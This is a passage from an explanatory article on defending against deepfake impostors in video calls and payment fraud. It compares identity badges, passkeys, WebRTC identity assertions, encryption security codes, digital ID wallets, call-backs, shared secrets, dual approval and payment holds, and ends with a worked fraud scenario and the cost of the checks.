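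World replies that the iris images are encrypted and stored only on the user's device, and that zero-knowledge proofs let people verify themselves without exposing personal data. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, points to the project's open-source code. These are reasonable answers to the fear of a central iris database, but they don't address the complaint that people were paid to consent. Employees may also feel pressured, because World offers to install Orbs in clients' offices and few people find it easy to refuse a manager's request.

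In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*, Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, calls World's product a "point-in-time verification system" built for consumers and cryptocurrency, not for companies. GetReal and World compete for the same customers. World responds that the latest version of its protocol can confirm that the same person remains present throughout an interaction. That may well be true, but a Zoom badge that lasts a day after one selfie doesn't confirm that the person is still present.

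### Accounts and passkeys

Calling companies can also verify the account a participant is using, which matters because people who join without signing in can usually choose their own display name. Webex warns that an unverified participant "may enter any name" and urges hosts to confirm who they are. According to Cisco's *Zero-Trust Security for Webex White Paper*, the participant list in encrypted Webex meetings shows whether someone other than Cisco, which owns Webex, has verified each person's identity. Zoom (2023) introduced a similar check for encrypted meetings through Okta, a company that manages employee logins. The check confirms that a participant's device key belongs to a member of a particular company account, according to Zoom's *7.12 Security Properties for E2EE Meetings*.

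The login should be hard to steal. A passkey is a key pair that Marta's phone or laptop creates for one website. At login, the site sends a random number, Marta unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number together with the site's address. If a fraudster lures her to a copy of the site, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. In a 2019 Google study, security keys, which work on the same principle, stopped every targeted phishing attack, while text-message codes stopped 76%. A thief who takes over a laptop after Marta has logged in can still use her account.

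A confirmation mark that the calling app draws outside the video is much harder to copy than one inside it. Beyond Identity's *RealityCheck for Zoom* describes a product that puts a badge on the user's camera picture after a login. An impostor with a virtual camera could presumably draw the same badge on a false picture.

Impostors can also exploit password resets. According to the University of North Carolina's *Zoom Identity Verification*, people who need a reset must come in person or show an identity document on a Zoom call, and the university refuses to do the check by phone or chat. That made sense when a live face was hard to fake, but an impostor with a face swap and a forged licence could now use the procedure to gain access to a genuine account. Chico State, a Californian university, has a stronger procedure, described in *Getting Ready for Remote ID Verification*. Staff email the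 Zoom link to the personal address already on file, so an impostor would also need access to that mailbox. Chico State also asks callers to turn off backgrounds and filters.

### Identity assertions in the browser

Web browsers have a standard way to attach a verified name to a call, but hardly anyone uses it. In the design Rescorla describes, Alice's browser sends the fingerprint of her call key to an identity provider, such as the organisation that runs her email. The provider returns an assertion, a statement that this fingerprint belongs to alice@example.org, and the browser adds it to the message that sets up the call.

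Bob's browser then loads the provider's checking program from a fixed address at example.org. The program returns a name and a fingerprint. W3C's *Identity for WebRTC 1.0* (2018) requires the browser to confirm that the fingerprint matches the key on the call and that the name belongs to the provider's domain. Alice could therefore call Bob through a poker site that neither of them trusts. If the site replaced her key with its own to listen in, the fingerprints would differ and the check would fail. If the browser displays the name, it must do so in a way that a web page can't imitate.

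Rescorla admits that the group behind the standard was "too optimistic about the enthusiasm" for it. W3C's specification has been a Candidate Recommendation since 2018, and Mozilla's *RTCIdentityAssertion* page still labels the browser feature experimental.

### Reading out a security code

End-to-end encrypted calls offer a different check, which protects against a dishonest calling company or someone who has broken into its servers. Such an attacker could give each participant a false key, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. To detect this, each participant's app calculates a code from the keys it has received, and the codes match only if everyone has the same keys.

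In Zoom the code has 39 digits, according to Zoom's *7.7 Meeting Leader Security Code*. The meeting's leader reads it aloud, and then each participant does the same. They have to do this again if the leader changes. Microsoft's *Use end-to-end encryption for Teams meetings* describes a similar 16-digit code.

The codes don't stop the frauds that companies mostly face. An impostor who joins the meeting as an ordinary participant receives the genuine keys and can read out the correct digits. Even against a dishonest server, the method depends on recognising the person who reads the code. If Marta and her clerk see different codes, the attacker can show the clerk a fake Marta reading the clerk's code.

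Jones, Chase and colleagues (2026) analysed this weakness formally in *On the Security of In-band Verification in End-to-End Encrypted Video Calls*. Earlier proofs assumed that people would compare codes over a separate, authenticated channel. In practice the codes are short-lived, so people compare them on the call they are trying to verify. Jones and colleagues proved that a version of this can be secure, but only if participants can reliably recognise one another and nobody can forge the video they rely on. Zoom's documentation suggests using a separate secure channel if deepfakes are a concern.

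Teams requires a paid add-on licence for encrypted meetings. These meetings don't allow recording, live captions, transcription, telephone dial-in or joining from a web browser.

### Official identity documents

Governments can supply the legal name that World's badge omits. Most modern passports contain a chip holding the owner's name and photograph, signed by the issuing state, and many phones can read it. Biometric Update's *World’s latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb* reports that World's app can read the chip too, but uses the information for anonymous proofs, such as the holder's age or nationality. World ranks an official document below an Orb scan in its levels of assurance. That ranking suits World, which wants to know whether each user is a unique human, but a clerk mostly needs to know whether the caller is Marta.

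EU legislation from 2024 gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, an app that can present signed official data. On a call, the wallet would need to sign a random number that the other participant's software had just created. Otherwise, an impostor could replay proof that the wallet's owner once gave to someone else, such as a car hire firm.

| Method | What it shows | Can an impostor with a perfect face swap still pass? |
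|---|---|---|
| Deep Face badge | An enrolled person passed a check, perhaps hours ago | Yes, after taking over an account with a live badge |
| Company login with a passkey | Someone is using Marta's account | Yes, with her unlocked laptop |
| WebRTC identity assertion | The call key belongs to a named account | Yes, with her logged-in account |
| Security code | Nobody has replaced the encryption keys | Yes, by joining as a participant |
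| Government credential tied to the call | Marta's legal name, from a device she controls | Yes, by tricking her into approving |

### Calling back, secrets, approvals and delays

Payment procedures can stop an impostor who has passed every technical check. The FBI advises companies to confirm payment requests in person or by telephone, and to look up the number themselves instead of using one that came with the request. Calling back works because the impostor controls the incoming call but normally not the telephone of the person being impersonated. The payment clerk has to place the call, since a second incoming call may come from the same gang.

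Shared secrets are quicker. In December 2024 the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word. A good secret doesn't appear on social media or in company documents. The person making the request has to say it first, because anyone who says it to an impostor has given it away. An authenticator app avoids reuse by showing both sides a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds, which leaves a guesser one chance in a million. But an impostor could phone the real Marta at the same moment, pretend to be the clerk and ask her for the code.

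Two-person approval prevents one deceived employee from sending money alone, but only if the second person checks independently. If each approver has a 20% chance of believing the impostor and they judge separately, 4% of attempts succeed. If the second approver joins the same call or trusts the first, the success rate rises towards 20%.

A delay gives the real Marta time to notice. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than the usual limit. This helps because money already sent may not be recovered. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team froze about two thirds of the money in the transfers it tried to stop, and Fideuram recovered only a little over half of its money.

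The evidence for these procedures comes mostly from individual cases, so nobody knows what share of frauds each one prevents. A personal question ended the call to Ferrari, and a second department stopped the transfer at the New York investment firm. But the Arup employee and the Singapore businessman contacted the real organisation only after they had paid.

### An urgent payment, step by step

At 4.10 p.m. on a Friday, a clerk in accounts joins a Zoom call and sees Marta. She says that the company is secretly buying a competitor and that a deposit of €480,000 must reach a new account by five o'clock. The caller is an impostor, but the clerk notices nothing odd, the detector raises no alert, and the fake face stays convincing through every gesture he asks for.

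The impostor has also taken over Marta's Zoom account, so the call comes from her account and carries the Human badge she earned that morning. If the clerk asks for a fresh Deep Face check, the impostor needs Marta's phone as well as a convincing selfie to pass it, but may claim that the phone's battery is flat.

Nobody at the company may pay a new account until they have spoken to the requester on the number in the staff directory. The clerk ends the video call and dials that number. Marta answers and says she has never heard of the deal, which stops the fraud however convincing the video was. If she didn't answer, the clerk would hold the payment, even past the deadline.

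Suppose the clerk is afraid of losing the deal and skips the call. The bank's software lets him enter the payment but requires a colleague to release it. She was not on the video call, finds no contract on file and rings Marta herself. If she approves the payment anyway, the company's rule for first payments to new accounts holds the money until Monday, and Marta gets an automatic message about the payment over the weekend.

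A call-back to Marta fails if a false chief executive has already deceived her, as happened to Fideuram's chairman. Someone therefore also has to verify the request itself, for instance by finding the seller's number in a public register and asking whether the sale exists. This also helps if somebody is threatening Marta, because she may confirm whatever they tell her to.

### What the checks cost

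Checking every payment this way would be slow, but companies can limit the checks to risky ones. If a company makes 2,000 payments a month and 60 go to new or changed accounts, ten-minute call-backs for those 60 would take about 10 hours a month, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000. The checks will sometimes make an urgent, legitimate deal miss its deadline. Managers have to accept in advance that staff may keep them waiting, because a clerk who expects a reprimand for calling the chief executive probably won't call.

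Credentials exclude more people. World had about 18 million verified users and 1,500 active Orbs in April 2026. Anyone can send a Deep Face request from World's app, but only someone with an Orb-verified ID can answer it. A waiting room that requires the check would shut out most suppliers, job applicants and customers, along with people who refuse an iris scan on principle. Company logins also exclude outsiders, and passkeys are little use to people without a suitable device.

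Call-backs need only a telephone, but they depend on a number that the clerk already had before the request or can find independently. For a new supplier, the clerk can find one through a company register or a contact at a firm that has dealt with the supplier before. There may be no such record for a private person who calls for the first time, so someone will have to meet them, ask for official documents through another channel, or accept the risk if the amount is small.
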